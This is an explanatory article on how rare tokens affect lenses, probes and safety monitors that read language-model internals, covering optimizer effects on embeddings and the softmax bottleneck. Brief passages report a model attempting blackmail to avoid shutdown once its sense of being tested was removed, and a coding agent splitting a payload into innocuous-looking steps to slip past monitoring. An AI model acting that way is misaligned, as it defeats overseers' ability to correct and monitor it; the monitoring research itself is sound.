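# Rare tokens and reading safety-relevant concepts from the internals of language models

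## Tokens, internal states and the tools that read them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It handles text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a symbol. The model turns its input into a prediction by computing vectors, which are long lists of numbers that make up its internal state. Researchers have built several kinds of tools to read that state. AI companies run some of them on live traffic to catch misuse, and safety researchers use others to look for signs of deception that don't appear in the output text.

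Some of these tools depend on a vector that the model has learned for each token. Rare tokens appear much less often in training than common ones, so their vectors tend to be poorly placed. This matters for safety because the ideas one most wants to detect, such as a particular nerve agent or an intention to deceive, may seldom appear in text. But a rare idea may not depend on a rare token, and whether it does varies by tool.

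### From token to logit

*interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), traces a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper through GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. The passage includes the phrase "We train GPT-3, an autoregressive language model". Before the network runs, a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the phrase into entries from GPT-2's 50,257-entry vocabulary. The vocabulary has entries for "We" and "train" but not for "GPT" or "autoregressive", so the tokenizer splits "GPT" into "G" and "PT", and "autoregressive" into "aut" and "oregressive".

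When a language model processes the token "aut", it first looks up the token's embedding, which is one row of a large table called the embedding matrix. In the largest GPT-2 model, each row holds 1,600 numbers. The model adds a vector for the token's position, and the sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) stress in *TIDE* that the model doesn't look up the token again in later layers, so whatever it retains about "aut" has to be carried in that vector.

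Forty-eight layers follow. In each, an attention module brings in information from earlier positions (here, perhaps, that the phrase describes a model), and a small network, the MLP, transforms the vector at its own position. Both add their output to the stream and leave the rest in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write out the sum. In shortened notation, the state after layer $\ell$ is

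$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

the embedding plus everything that the layers have written so far.

After the last layer the model normalises the vector, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The inner product of a token's row with the normalised state is the token's score, or logit. With $u_v$ for the row of token $v$ and $\hat h$ for the normalised final state,

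$$z_v = u_v \cdot \hat h = \lVert u_v\rVert \, \lVert \hat h\rVert \cos\theta_v ,$$

where $\theta_v$ is the angle between the two vectors. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}} .$$

A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. GPT-2's top candidate after "aut" is correctly "oregressive".

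The problem with rare tokens follows from the formula for the logit. At any one position, $\hat h$ is the same for the whole vocabulary, so the ranking of tokens depends only on the length and direction of each token's row. If training has left a token's row pointing in the wrong direction, the token ranks low even where the state clearly encodes the corresponding idea.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so its embeddings are called tied. A model with two separate matrices has untied embeddings. Tying saves a larger share of the parameters in small models. In Pythia, a family of untied research models, the two matrices hold more than 73% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter version and about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026, *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*). Small models therefore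 often have tied embeddings, while large ones mostly do not. Qwen3 models, for example, have tied embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and untied ones from 8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3 as untied.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) found that a token's embedding and unembedding vectors are largely orthogonal in untied models. Lopardo and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.01 between them in an untied version of OLMo-1B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They also found that a tied matrix resembles the unembedding of a comparable untied model more than its embedding (0.72 against 0.53, after fitting a linear map between the matrices), so output prediction shapes the shared matrix more than input does.

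In principle, a rare token in an untied model can have a usable embedding and a useless unembedding row, or the reverse. The model may process a word correctly on input while a tool that ranks tokens by their unembedding rows never lists it. A tied model has only one vector per token, so a defect in that vector affects both input and output.

### Lenses, probes and monitors

A lens translates an internal state into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. Nothing forces one to wait for the last layer before applying the unembedding, and nostalgebraist simply applied it to the layers in between. At "aut", some intermediate layers gave "oreceptor" as the best continuation and later ones settled on "oregressive". Newer lenses first convert the intermediate state into a form closer to what the output layer normally receives. One of them is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues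 (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced at Anthropic; it ranks tokens by the average effect of a state on what the model outputs now or later. All of these lenses share the general form

$$\text{score}_v = u_v \cdot \mathrm{norm}\big(T_\ell(h_\ell)\big),$$

and differ only in the conversion $T_\ell$. The row $u_v$ is there every time. A lens therefore uses the unembedding at every reading, and a badly placed row distorts the reading whatever conversion comes before it.

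A probe is a small classifier trained on internal states to detect one chosen concept. Training one involves collecting states from texts with and without the concept, then fitting a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score $s = w \cdot h_\ell + b$ separates the two groups. The direction comes from the labelled examples, so the score does not depend on any token's row in the unembedding. A probe detects only the concept it was trained on, whereas a lens can list concepts that nobody had thought to look for. A rare token in the input can still affect a probe, because the state it reads began as a sum that includes the token's embedding, which may be poor.

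A monitor is a probe, lens or other reader running on live traffic, together with a rule for raising alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the usual rule, which is to run a countermeasure if the probe's score exceeds a threshold. This work informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Monitoring software such as *Undercurrent* (2026) separates inline probes, which can stop the model's output midway, from probes that run asynchronously. The main alternative, a text monitor, is a second language model that reads the conversation and costs far more to run.

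A recent example is Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, which has about 350,000 parameters and scores every token as the company's Beam model generates it. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. At that setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a text monitor built on the model Kimi K3. Running the probe on one additional GPU slowed output by 0.6%.

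### How uneven token frequencies are

A small part of a tokenizer's vocabulary makes up most of any text. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *FR-Spec*, counted a billion tokens of training text with the Llama-3 tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. The rarest three quarters of those entries accounted for less than 5% of the text. *Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding* (2025) reports an even more concentrated distribution in 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, where some 16,000 entries covered 95%.

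For training, the ratio between the counts of common and rare tokens matters more than the totals. A token's embedding receives a direct correction only when the token occurs in the current batch of text. Jaiswal and colleagues estimated that, over a training run of 200 billion tokens, this happens about 1,660 times for a token that occurs once in their reference corpus and about 1.66 billion times for the most common tokens. A longer run raises both numbers, but the second remains about a million times the first.

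Larger vocabularies do not even out token frequencies. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Chung and Kim, 2025) compared vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 entries. Even the smallest had a single token for nearly all of the 2,500 most frequent words, which make up about three quarters of the training text, so the larger ones added mostly rare tokens.

Most rare words have no token of their own. *Tokenization with Split Trees* (2026) reports 58 million distinct word-like chunks in 175 gigabytes of English text, with the most frequent 700,000 covering 99% of occurrences. A vocabulary of 100,000 or 200,000 entries can't hold most of these chunks, so the tokenizer spells the rest from fragments, which may be very common.

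### Rare tokens, rare concepts and rare events

"Rare" can mean three things that are easy to confuse in discussions of monitoring. A rare token is a vocabulary entry that seldom occurs in the training text. A rare concept is an idea that the training text seldom expresses, whichever tokens are used to express it. A rare event is a behaviour that seldom occurs in the traffic a monitor watches.

A common token such as "fake" can indicate an uncommon idea. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. While the model was still reading the emails, the J-lens listed "fake" and "fictional". The natural interpretation is that the model's state encoded the idea that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for such tokens from that state, the model attempted blackmail in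 13 of 180 runs, up from none. This reading matters for safety, and token rarity is unlikely to undermine it because "fake" is common. The same list of test-related tokens also includes "faker" and "sham", which are presumably much rarer tokens for much the same idea.

The name of a nerve agent may be the opposite case, a rare concept that the tokenizer splits into common fragments. Each fragment can have an excellent vector, but none of them means the nerve agent. Barez and colleagues give the harmless example of "photoperiodism". If a lens lists only "photo", a reader cannot tell which of many words it belongs to. In the blackmail experiment, Gurnee and colleagues print one of the readings as "black[mail]", leaving the second half to context. Better vectors for rare tokens would not make either word easier to identify.

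How rare an event is depends on the traffic a model receives. A service for toxicologists may get questions about nerve agents every day, even if the training text seldom mentions them. A dangerous event can also consist entirely of ordinary tokens and ideas. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that one of OpenAI's coding agents split the construction of a payload into small steps so that no single step looked obviously problematic. Rare events are hard to monitor because false alarms can far outnumber true ones and because developers have few real cases to learn from. If one conversation in a million is harmful and a monitor wrongly flags 5% of the rest, a million conversations yield about 50,000 false alarms and at most one true one. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, write that developers typically have abundant examples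 of aligned behaviour and only a handful of misaligned ones.

### When a monitor raises no alarm

When a monitor raises no alarm about a dangerous concept, someone who relies on it needs to know whether the concept is absent or present but badly read.

A small experiment by nostalgebraist shows how hard it can be to interpret a word's absence from a logit lens reading. The prompt used the fairly uncommon word "plasma" in one sentence, then repeated the wording up to the point where "plasma" had to come again. GPT-2 predicted the word correctly, but the lens ranked it low at that position through almost the whole network and brought it to the top only in the very last layers. Anyone reading a middle layer would have missed it, and could not have determined from the reading alone whether the word had not yet reached that position or was already there in a form the lens could not decode.

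A misplaced row in the unembedding is one possible cause of such a miss, but there are others. The concept may need several tokens. A probe may have low accuracy because the information is missing or, as Barez and colleagues note, because the probe is too weak to extract it. The threshold can also be too high. One monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.957, meaning that it scored a random positive case above a random negative one 95.7% of the time, but it caught only 64% of positives at the threshold chosen to keep false alarms to 5%. Finally, some computations may bypass the representations a lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues state that they do not claim all misaligned reasoning passes through the representations their lens picks up.

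No published experiment appears to measure what share of a monitor's misses comes from token frequency. The case for taking this possible cause seriously rests on how training has been shown to affect the vectors of rare tokens, and on which tools use those vectors.

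## How training shapes the vectors of rare tokens

A language model learns the vectors of its tokens by predicting text. At each position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the target, the token that actually comes next. The training program then computes the gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

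### Push and pull on a single row

With $t$ for the target, the loss at one position is

$$L = -\log p_t = \log \sum_w e^{z_w} - z_t .$$

Its derivative with respect to the logit of any token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - y_v ,$$

where $y_v$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Because the logit is the inner product of the token's unembedding row $u_v$ with the final state $\hat h$, a step of plain gradient descent changes the row by

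$$\Delta u_v = -\eta\,(p_v - y_v)\,\hat h ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The target's row moves towards the state by $\eta(1-p_t)$ times $\hat h$. Every other row moves away from it, by $\eta p_v$ times $\hat h$.

If a token occurs once in a million positions, its row receives one pull and 999,999 pushes over those positions. Each push is only as strong as the probability the model gives the token at that position. If that probability averages one in a million, matching the token's actual frequency, the pushes have a total strength of about 1, and the single pull has about the same strength.

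The balance is much worse at the start of training. An untrained model with GPT-2's vocabulary gives every token a probability of about 1 in 50,000, which is 20 times too high for this token. Until the model learns that the token is rare, its row receives about 20 units of push for each unit of pull. The pushes come from all kinds of contexts, so they move the row away from whatever those contexts have in common. The pull comes only from the few contexts in which the token occurs, and the model can learn the token's meaning only from these.

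### Tokens that never occur

Gao, He and colleagues (2019) named the resulting distortion in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They trained a translation model on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences, using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Almost any two of its token vectors had a positive cosine similarity, and the vectors formed a narrow cone on one side of the origin in a two-dimensional projection. Word vectors learned with Word2Vec, an older method, spread out around the origin in the same kind of plot.

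To explain the cone, Gao and colleagues began with a vocabulary entry that never occurs in the training text. Such a token receives pushes and no pulls. If everything else in the model stays fixed, the part of the loss that depends on its row $u$ is

$$\sum_i \log\!\left(e^{u\cdot h_i} + C_i\right),$$

where $h_i$ is the state at training position $i$ and $C_i$ collects the other tokens' contributions. Every term shrinks as $u\cdot h_i$ becomes more negative. Suppose that some direction has a negative inner product with every state. Moving the row along that direction lowers all the terms at once and never stops lowering them, so the best row is infinitely long. Gao and colleagues proved that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the states does not contain the origin. (The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that encloses them all.)

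Whether real states meet this condition depends on the last normalisation in the model. Their model used LayerNorm, which standardises the entries of a vector, then multiplies entry $j$ by a learned gain $g_j$ and adds a learned bias $b_j$. As a result, the direction with entries $1/g_j$ has the same inner product with every state, $\sum_j b_j/g_j$. The hull can contain the origin only if this sum is exactly zero, which training would hardly ever produce. If the sum is close to zero, however, this guarantee is quite weak, because a row can move far along this direction while its logit falls very little. Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which has no bias and does not subtract the mean, so the argument does not cover them, though their states may still lie to one side of the origin.

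No row becomes infinitely long in practice, and most vocabulary entries do occur sometimes. For a token that occurs in a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of sentences, the loss is a mixture of the sentences without it, with weight $1-\varepsilon$, and the sentences with it. Gao and colleagues bounded how far the second group can move the best row away from where the first group alone would put it:

$$\lVert u^* - u^*_\varepsilon\rVert^2 \le \frac{4\varepsilon B}{\alpha - \varepsilon(\alpha+\beta)} .$$

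Here $\alpha$ is the minimum curvature of the loss on the sentences without the token, and $B$ and $\beta$ bound the size and the downward curvature, respectively, of the loss on the sentences that contain it. Two rare tokens are absent from nearly the same set of sentences, so their best rows should lie close together regardless of what the tokens mean.

The bound is weak when the curvature $\alpha$ is small. The prediction loss's curvature with respect to a token's row is proportional to $p_v(1-p_v)$, which is tiny for a rare token. The bound is therefore useful mainly when something else adds curvature, such as weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. The theorem also holds the rest of the model fixed, so it cannot show how rare tokens affect common ones.

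### Freezing the rare tokens

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) studied this question in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* by training a six-layer language model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They divided the model's vocabulary by frequency into frequent (30% of entries), medium (50%) and rare (20%) groups. In snapshots from early in training, the rare tokens' vectors moved away from the shared cluster first and the others followed, which fits the arithmetic of the first training steps.

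The researchers then trained the model again with the rare vectors frozen at their random starting values. They measured isotropy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the vectors spread evenly over all directions. Freezing the rare vectors raised the isotropy of the frequent vectors from 0.426 to 0.840, although the frequent vectors still trained as before. When the researchers froze the rare vectors for only part of the run, the isotropy of the rare vectors fell steeply as soon as they began training, and the isotropy of the frequent vectors fell afterward.

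Freezing made the model much worse at predicting rare tokens. Their perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among, rose from 814 to 3,018. Perplexity for frequent tokens barely changed (16.58 without freezing, 16.48 with it). The frozen rare vectors scored 0.831 for isotropy because random vectors are well spread, so a high isotropy score doesn't prove that token vectors carry meaning.

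To find the cause, Yu and colleagues split the gradient of a rare token's row $u_r$ into three sums over training positions:

$$\nabla_{u_r} L = \underbrace{\sum_{\text{target is } r}(p_r-1)\,h}_{\text{(a)}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\text{target is not rare}} p_r\,h}_{\text{(b)}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\text{target is another rare token}} p_r\,h}_{\text{(c)}}$$

Part (a) is the pull, while (b) and (c) are pushes. With only (c) switched off, overall isotropy was 0.317, close to the 0.293 of normal training, and the perplexity of rare tokens was 645. With (b) off, that perplexity was almost ten times lower, so the damage came mostly from (b), the push from contexts whose next token is common. This is direct causal evidence, which is scarce in this literature, but it comes from one small model.

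### A common shift and its origin in Adam

In *Too Much in Common*, Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) described the cone more simply. They found that the token vectors share a displacement from the origin and spread almost evenly around their mean. A round cloud of points looks like a narrow cone when angles are measured from a point well outside it. The usual explanation for the displacement was that every vector except the target token's moves away from the current state, so most vectors move together most of the time.

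Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, showed that this explanation is incomplete. At any position the probabilities sum to one, and so do the values $y_v$. The gradients of all the rows therefore cancel:

$$\sum_v (p_v - y_v)\,\hat h = 0 .$$

The pushes on all the other rows together exactly cancel the pull on the target's row. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the gradient of each batch directly, the mean of the rows therefore does not change, even though individual rows move a long way.

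Few developers train language models with SGD. Most use Adam, which keeps two running averages for each number in the model, one of its gradient, $m$, and one of its squared gradient, $s$, known as the second moment. Adam then changes the number by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{s}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured $s$ during training and found it roughly proportional to the token's frequency. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, its second moment is about 10,000 times smaller, and a gradient of a given size moves it about 100 times as far. Adam thus enlarges the pushes on rare rows relative to the pulls on frequent ones. The updates no longer cancel, and the mean drifts.

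They tested this by training pairs of models that differed only in the second moment Adam used for the token vectors. One model in each pair used standard Adam. The other used a variant called Coupled Adam, which gives every token the average second moment over the whole vocabulary. For a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text, the mean token vector was 0.82 times as long as the average token vector with standard Adam, and 0.03 times as long with Coupled Adam. If all token vectors were equally long, a ratio of 0.82 would mean an average cosine similarity of about 0.67 between randomly chosen tokens. Isotropy was 0.10 with standard Adam and 0.83 with Coupled Adam.

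The shift grew as training went on. In the same 125-million-parameter model, the ratio was 0.67 after 5 billion tokens and 0.75 after 10 billion. Cosine similarities between token vectors had a correlation of only 0.05 with benchmark ratings of word similarity, compared with 0.57 under Coupled Adam. Part of that gap may come from the shift itself, which dominates the cosines between all pairs of vectors but could be subtracted after training.

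Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, worked out which optimizers keep the mean unembedding row fixed. SGD does, with or without momentum, because its updates are linear in past gradients. So do Shampoo and Muon, two methods that transform the whole gradient matrix in ways that preserve the zero sum. Methods that rescale each number separately do not keep it fixed. These include Adam, RMSProp (in effect Adam without the average $m$), AMSGrad, Adafactor, Lion and sign descent. If such a method multiplies the averaged gradient $m_{vj}$ of row $v$ in dimension $j$ by a factor $d_{vj}$, one step changes the mean row by

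$$\Delta \bar u_j = -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_v\!\left(d_{vj},\, m_{vj}\right),$$

the covariance taken over the vocabulary. The mean moves whenever the size of the factor goes along with the sign of the gradient, as it does when rare tokens have both large factors and a steady push.

Kar tested this division of training methods on a small classifier with 512 classes, 128 of which never occurred. After 300 steps, the mean row had moved only by rounding error under the methods that should preserve it, and by 0.36 to 1.4 under the others. Which group Muon belongs to makes little difference in practice, because developers usually apply Muon to the hidden layers and train the output layer with AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay.

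### Why softmax ignores the shift

A common shift looks dramatic in measurements of angles but may have no effect on what the model predicts. Adding the same vector $a$ to every unembedding row raises every logit at a given position by the same amount, $c = a\cdot\hat h$, and the softmax function cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{z_v + c}}{\sum_w e^{z_w + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_v}}{e^{c}\sum_w e^{z_w}} = p_v .$$

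The shift also leaves the ranking of tokens at that position unchanged, including in a lens reading. It does not affect the training of earlier layers, because the term it adds to their gradient, $\sum_v (p_v-y_v)\,a$, is zero. In an untied model without weight decay, and with exact arithmetic, removing the shift after every step would give the same predictions throughout training.

Kar lists the conditions under which the shift matters. In a tied model, it also moves the input embeddings, where no softmax cancels it. Weight decay acts on the shifted rows, as do auxiliary penalties that keep logits from growing too large. Very large logits can also cause rounding errors in low-precision training. Still, in an untied model, a narrow cone of unembedding rows is not in itself evidence that the model predicts rare tokens badly.

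### A bias against rare tokens that softmax does not cancel

Kar's main result is about a separate effect of the same optimizers, one that does change predictions. Kar analyzes a token's output bias, a number that some models add to the token's logit in every context. Suppose the model predicts the token with probability $p$, the token occurs once every $N$ batches, and a batch holds $B$ tokens, so the token's frequency is $q = 1/(NB)$. In the one batch that contains the token, the gradient of the bias is large and negative, $p - 1/B$. In each of the other $N-1$ batches, it is small and positive, $p$. Under SGD, the single step up and the many steps down cancel when $p = q$, as they should.

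RMSProp divides each step by the root of a running average of squared gradients, and this average is highest just after the token has occurred. The optimizer thus divides the one upward step by a large number. Over the following gap the average decays, and the downward steps grow. The speed of the decay depends on a setting called $\beta_2$, with a memory of about $1/(1-\beta_2)$ steps, or 20 steps for $\beta_2 = 0.95$. At that setting the upward step can never exceed about 4.5 learning rates, however rare the token, while each downward step can approach a full learning rate if the gap is long enough. Up and down balance only at a probability $p^*$ below the token's true frequency. For long gaps, Kar derived

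$$\frac{p^*}{q} \to \rho(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2\left(e^{\kappa/2}-1\right)}, \qquad \kappa = N(1-\beta_2) = \frac{1-\beta_2}{qB} .$$

The quantity $\kappa$ is the gap between the token's occurrences, measured in units of the optimizer's memory. The token ends up with 97.5% of its proper probability at $\kappa = 0.1$, 77% at $\kappa = 1$, 22% at $\kappa = 5$, and 3.4% at $\kappa = 10$. The learning rate does not appear in the formula, so lowering it only makes the probability settle more slowly.

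The bias becomes substantial once $\kappa$ exceeds 1, that is, for frequencies below $(1-\beta_2)/B$. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and a batch of 4,096 tokens, this threshold is

$$\frac{0.05}{4{,}096} \approx 1.2\times 10^{-5},$$

or 1.2 occurrences in 100,000 tokens. Most of a vocabulary lies below it. In Zhao and colleagues' count with the Llama-3 tokenizer, the rarest three quarters of the vocabulary, some 96,000 entries, made up less than 5% of the text. At most about 4,100 of them can be more frequent than the threshold, so more than 70% of the vocabulary falls under it.

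Developers train large models with much larger batches. For four million tokens per batch, the threshold is

$$\frac{0.05}{4{,}000{,}000} = 1.25\times 10^{-8},$$

or 1.25 occurrences in 100 million tokens, which only the extreme tail of a vocabulary fails to reach. One example is a token that occurs 1,660 times in 200 billion, which is Jaiswal and colleagues' estimate for an entry seen once in their reference corpus. Its $\kappa$ is about 1.5, and the formula gives it two thirds of its proper probability. That lowers its logit by 0.4, a small error compared with the gaps between candidates in most predictions.

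The formula assumes that a token's occurrences are evenly spaced, but real tokens arrive irregularly. Kar simulated a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens without any context. Up to a $\kappa$ of about 1, the bias was small and sometimes slightly in the opposite direction. At higher $\kappa$, it was much larger than the formula predicted, because unusually long gaps between occurrences have a disproportionate effect. Near $\kappa = 5$, one version of RMSProp left tokens with about 3% of their proper probability instead of the predicted 22%.

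Kar also trained a small language model on artificial text generated by a known random process. The vocabulary had 4,096 entries, half of which never occurred, and each batch had 256 examples. The table gives the results for tokens that occurred in fewer than about one batch in twenty. The last column shows how far the model's predictions were from the true distribution over all tokens (lower is better).

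| Optimizer | Mean logit | Rare tokens' probability relative to their frequency | Divergence from the true distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.00 | 80% | 0.094 |
| Coupled Adam, $\beta_2=0.95$ | 0.00 | 84% | 0.124 |
| AMSGrad, $\beta_2=0.95$ | −5.25 | 87% | 0.124 |
| Adam, $\beta_2=0.999$ | −8.45 | 94% | 0.159 |
| AdamW, $\beta_2=0.95$ | −16.04 | 11% | 0.183 |
| RMSProp, $\beta_2=0.95$ | −53.42 | 7% | 0.219 |
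| Adam, $\beta_2=0.95$ | −46.83 | 7% | 0.228 |

SGD has no such bias, so its 80% reflects unfinished training, and differences of that size mean little. The drop to 7% is far larger. AMSGrad, which never lets its divisor shrink, and Adam with a long memory both moved the mean logit without underrating rare tokens, so the common shift and the bias are separate effects. Subtracting the mean row would remove the shift but not the bias. The table does not show that the bias alone makes predictions worse, since Adam with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ handles rare tokens best but fits the distribution less well than AMSGrad.

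The same experiment is relevant to Gao's case of tokens that never occur. Those entries had an average log-probability of −13.5 with SGD and −27.4 with Adam at $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which makes them about a million times less likely with Adam than with SGD.

Kar leaves open whether anyone could measure the bias in a large language model. The theory covers an output bias, which many large models lack, and the gradient of an unembedding row also depends on the contexts in which its token occurs. By the formula, the effect should appear in very few entries when pretraining uses batches of millions of tokens. It is more likely to appear in fine-tuning, which often uses small batches, although a short run may end before the probabilities have settled.

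### Anisotropy without rare tokens

The cone, the shift and the bias all concern the vectors a model stores for its tokens. Researchers have also found anisotropy in the internal states a model computes from text, but they disagree about whether rare tokens cause this too.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, looked for anisotropy in models with few or no rare tokens. Models that read and write single characters or bytes were at least as anisotropic as models with ordinary vocabularies. So were many models for speech and images. In every layer of the speech models, two randomly chosen states had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2. The image models ViT and MiT were exceptions, and most image models built on convolutions instead of attention spread their states evenly.

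Godey and colleagues offer an alternative explanation based on the attention mechanism. An attention module uses the inner products between a query vector from one position and key vectors from others to determine where it draws information from. When they added a common displacement to the inputs of an untrained layer, attention became more concentrated on a few positions. They then followed BERT, an older language model, through its training. The average query and the average key in each module drifted into alignment, in the same or in opposite directions, while attention grew more concentrated. Training may thus favour a shared displacement because it helps the model attend selectively. They acknowledge that they have found a correlation between these changes but have not established causation.

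Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large models in the Pythia family are isotropic, meaning that their hidden states spread evenly around the origin. These models use ordinary tokens and ordinary attention, so neither makes anisotropy inevitable. Machina and Mercer trace the even spread to the final LayerNorm, which training had adjusted towards isotropy, and report that anisotropic models do not develop in the way earlier theory predicted. Their finding also limits how far Gao's theorem applies in practice, because when states spread evenly around the origin, hardly any direction can have a strongly negative dot product with all of them.

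Some of the unevenness appears to be useful to the model. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) examines the few last-layer dimensions that take extreme values. Together with the unembedding matrix, these dimensions raise the logits of frequent tokens by default, and the remaining dimensions can jointly outweigh them when a different token should come next. Without this default, a model would have to recompute ordinary word frequencies at every position.

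In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose another way that frequency matters. They treat the states near a given meaning as lying close to a curved surface. Samples that cluster tightly around one point carry little information about the curvature, so training mostly reinforces the tangent directions, the flat directions that touch the surface at that point. Frequent tokens should be the most tightly clustered. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of more frequent tokens tended to move less between checkpoints after the initial warm-up phase of training (a correlation of about −0.5). In the two EuroBERT models, which learn by filling in masked words in a multilingual corpus, the correlations were only −0.2 and 0.1.

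They then estimated the tangent directions in ten models from the directions in which early activations varied most. Gradients were often at least ten times as strong along these directions as along others. The effect was generally strongest early in training. In the middle layer of EuroBERT-610m, for example, the ratio fell from 21 to 2.3. Some of this concentration is expected, because the gradient of a layer's weights is a sum of products with that layer's activations, so it is larger along directions in which the activations vary more. A second test by Bernas and colleagues is harder to explain this way. Removing the tangent directions from the gradients usually made what remained more isotropic, while removing the same number of other directions hardly did.

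Bernas and colleagues start from an earlier finding that frequent tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones, but this pattern may depend on the optimizer. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's 125-million-parameter model, after 20 billion tokens of training, the correlation between vector length and token frequency was −0.66 under standard Adam and +0.77 under Coupled Adam. The larger movements of rare tokens between checkpoints would also be expected from an optimizer that gives those tokens larger steps, whatever the shape of the surface on which their meanings lie.

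## What the output layer cannot express

Poorly placed rows are one reason a model may underrate a rare token, but the output layer also has a limit that better training could not remove. It computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary from a state of far fewer numbers, so the logits cannot all vary independently. In the open model Olmo 3 8B, for example, 4,096 numbers determine 100,352 logits.

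### The softmax bottleneck

When the unembedding matrix has more rows than columns, some rows are combinations of others, and the same relation holds between their logits in every context. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) gives the example of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", whose rows form a parallelogram. If the parallelogram is exact, then $u_{\text{king}} - u_{\text{man}} = u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{woman}}$. Taking the inner product with any state gives $z_{\text{king}} + z_{\text{woman}} = z_{\text{queen}} + z_{\text{man}}$, and therefore

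$$p_{\text{king}}\; p_{\text{woman}} = p_{\text{queen}}\; p_{\text{man}} .$$

Suppose a sentence should continue with "king" or "woman", each with probability one half. The model cannot express this distribution. If it gives both words the same probability $p$, the other two words must have a combined probability of at least $2p$, so $p$ cannot exceed one quarter.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, stated the general limit. Take $N$ contexts and write the model's logits as a matrix with one row per context and one column per token. This matrix is the product $HU^\top$, where $H$ holds the $N$ final states and $U$ is the unembedding. Its rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows, is at most $d$, the number of dimensions in a state. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts one number from each row, which raises the rank by at most 1.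 Now let $A$ be the matrix of true log-probabilities. If

$$d < \operatorname{rank}(A) - 1,$$

then the model gives a wrong distribution in at least one context, whatever its parameters.

Nobody knows the rank of $A$ for a natural language, because nobody can observe the true probabilities. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that it is high. They argue that word probabilities depend on context in ways too varied for a few hundred dimensions to capture. For example, "north" often precedes "korea" in an article on international politics but not in a textbook on American history. They also tested a model that averages several softmax distributions, which removes the rank limit. On a corpus with a 10,000-word vocabulary, the log-probability matrix had rank 400 for an ordinary 400-dimensional model and rank 9,981 for a mixture of 15 softmaxes. Test perplexity fell from 58.95 to 55.97. A variant that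 mixed the states before a single softmax, and so kept the rank limit, reached 57.55, so nearly half of the gain did not come from the higher rank.

The theorem does not specify how large the errors are or which tokens they affect. They need not affect the most likely token. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proved that two dimensions are enough to bring the top token's probability in every context as close to the correct value as desired. The construction places the rows of the output matrix at different points on a circle. A state that points along a token's row then ranks that token first, and lengthening the state raises the token's probability from $1/V$ towards 1, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extended this result to the top $m$ tokens and found that even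 a random output matrix can give them accurate probabilities for rather large $m$.

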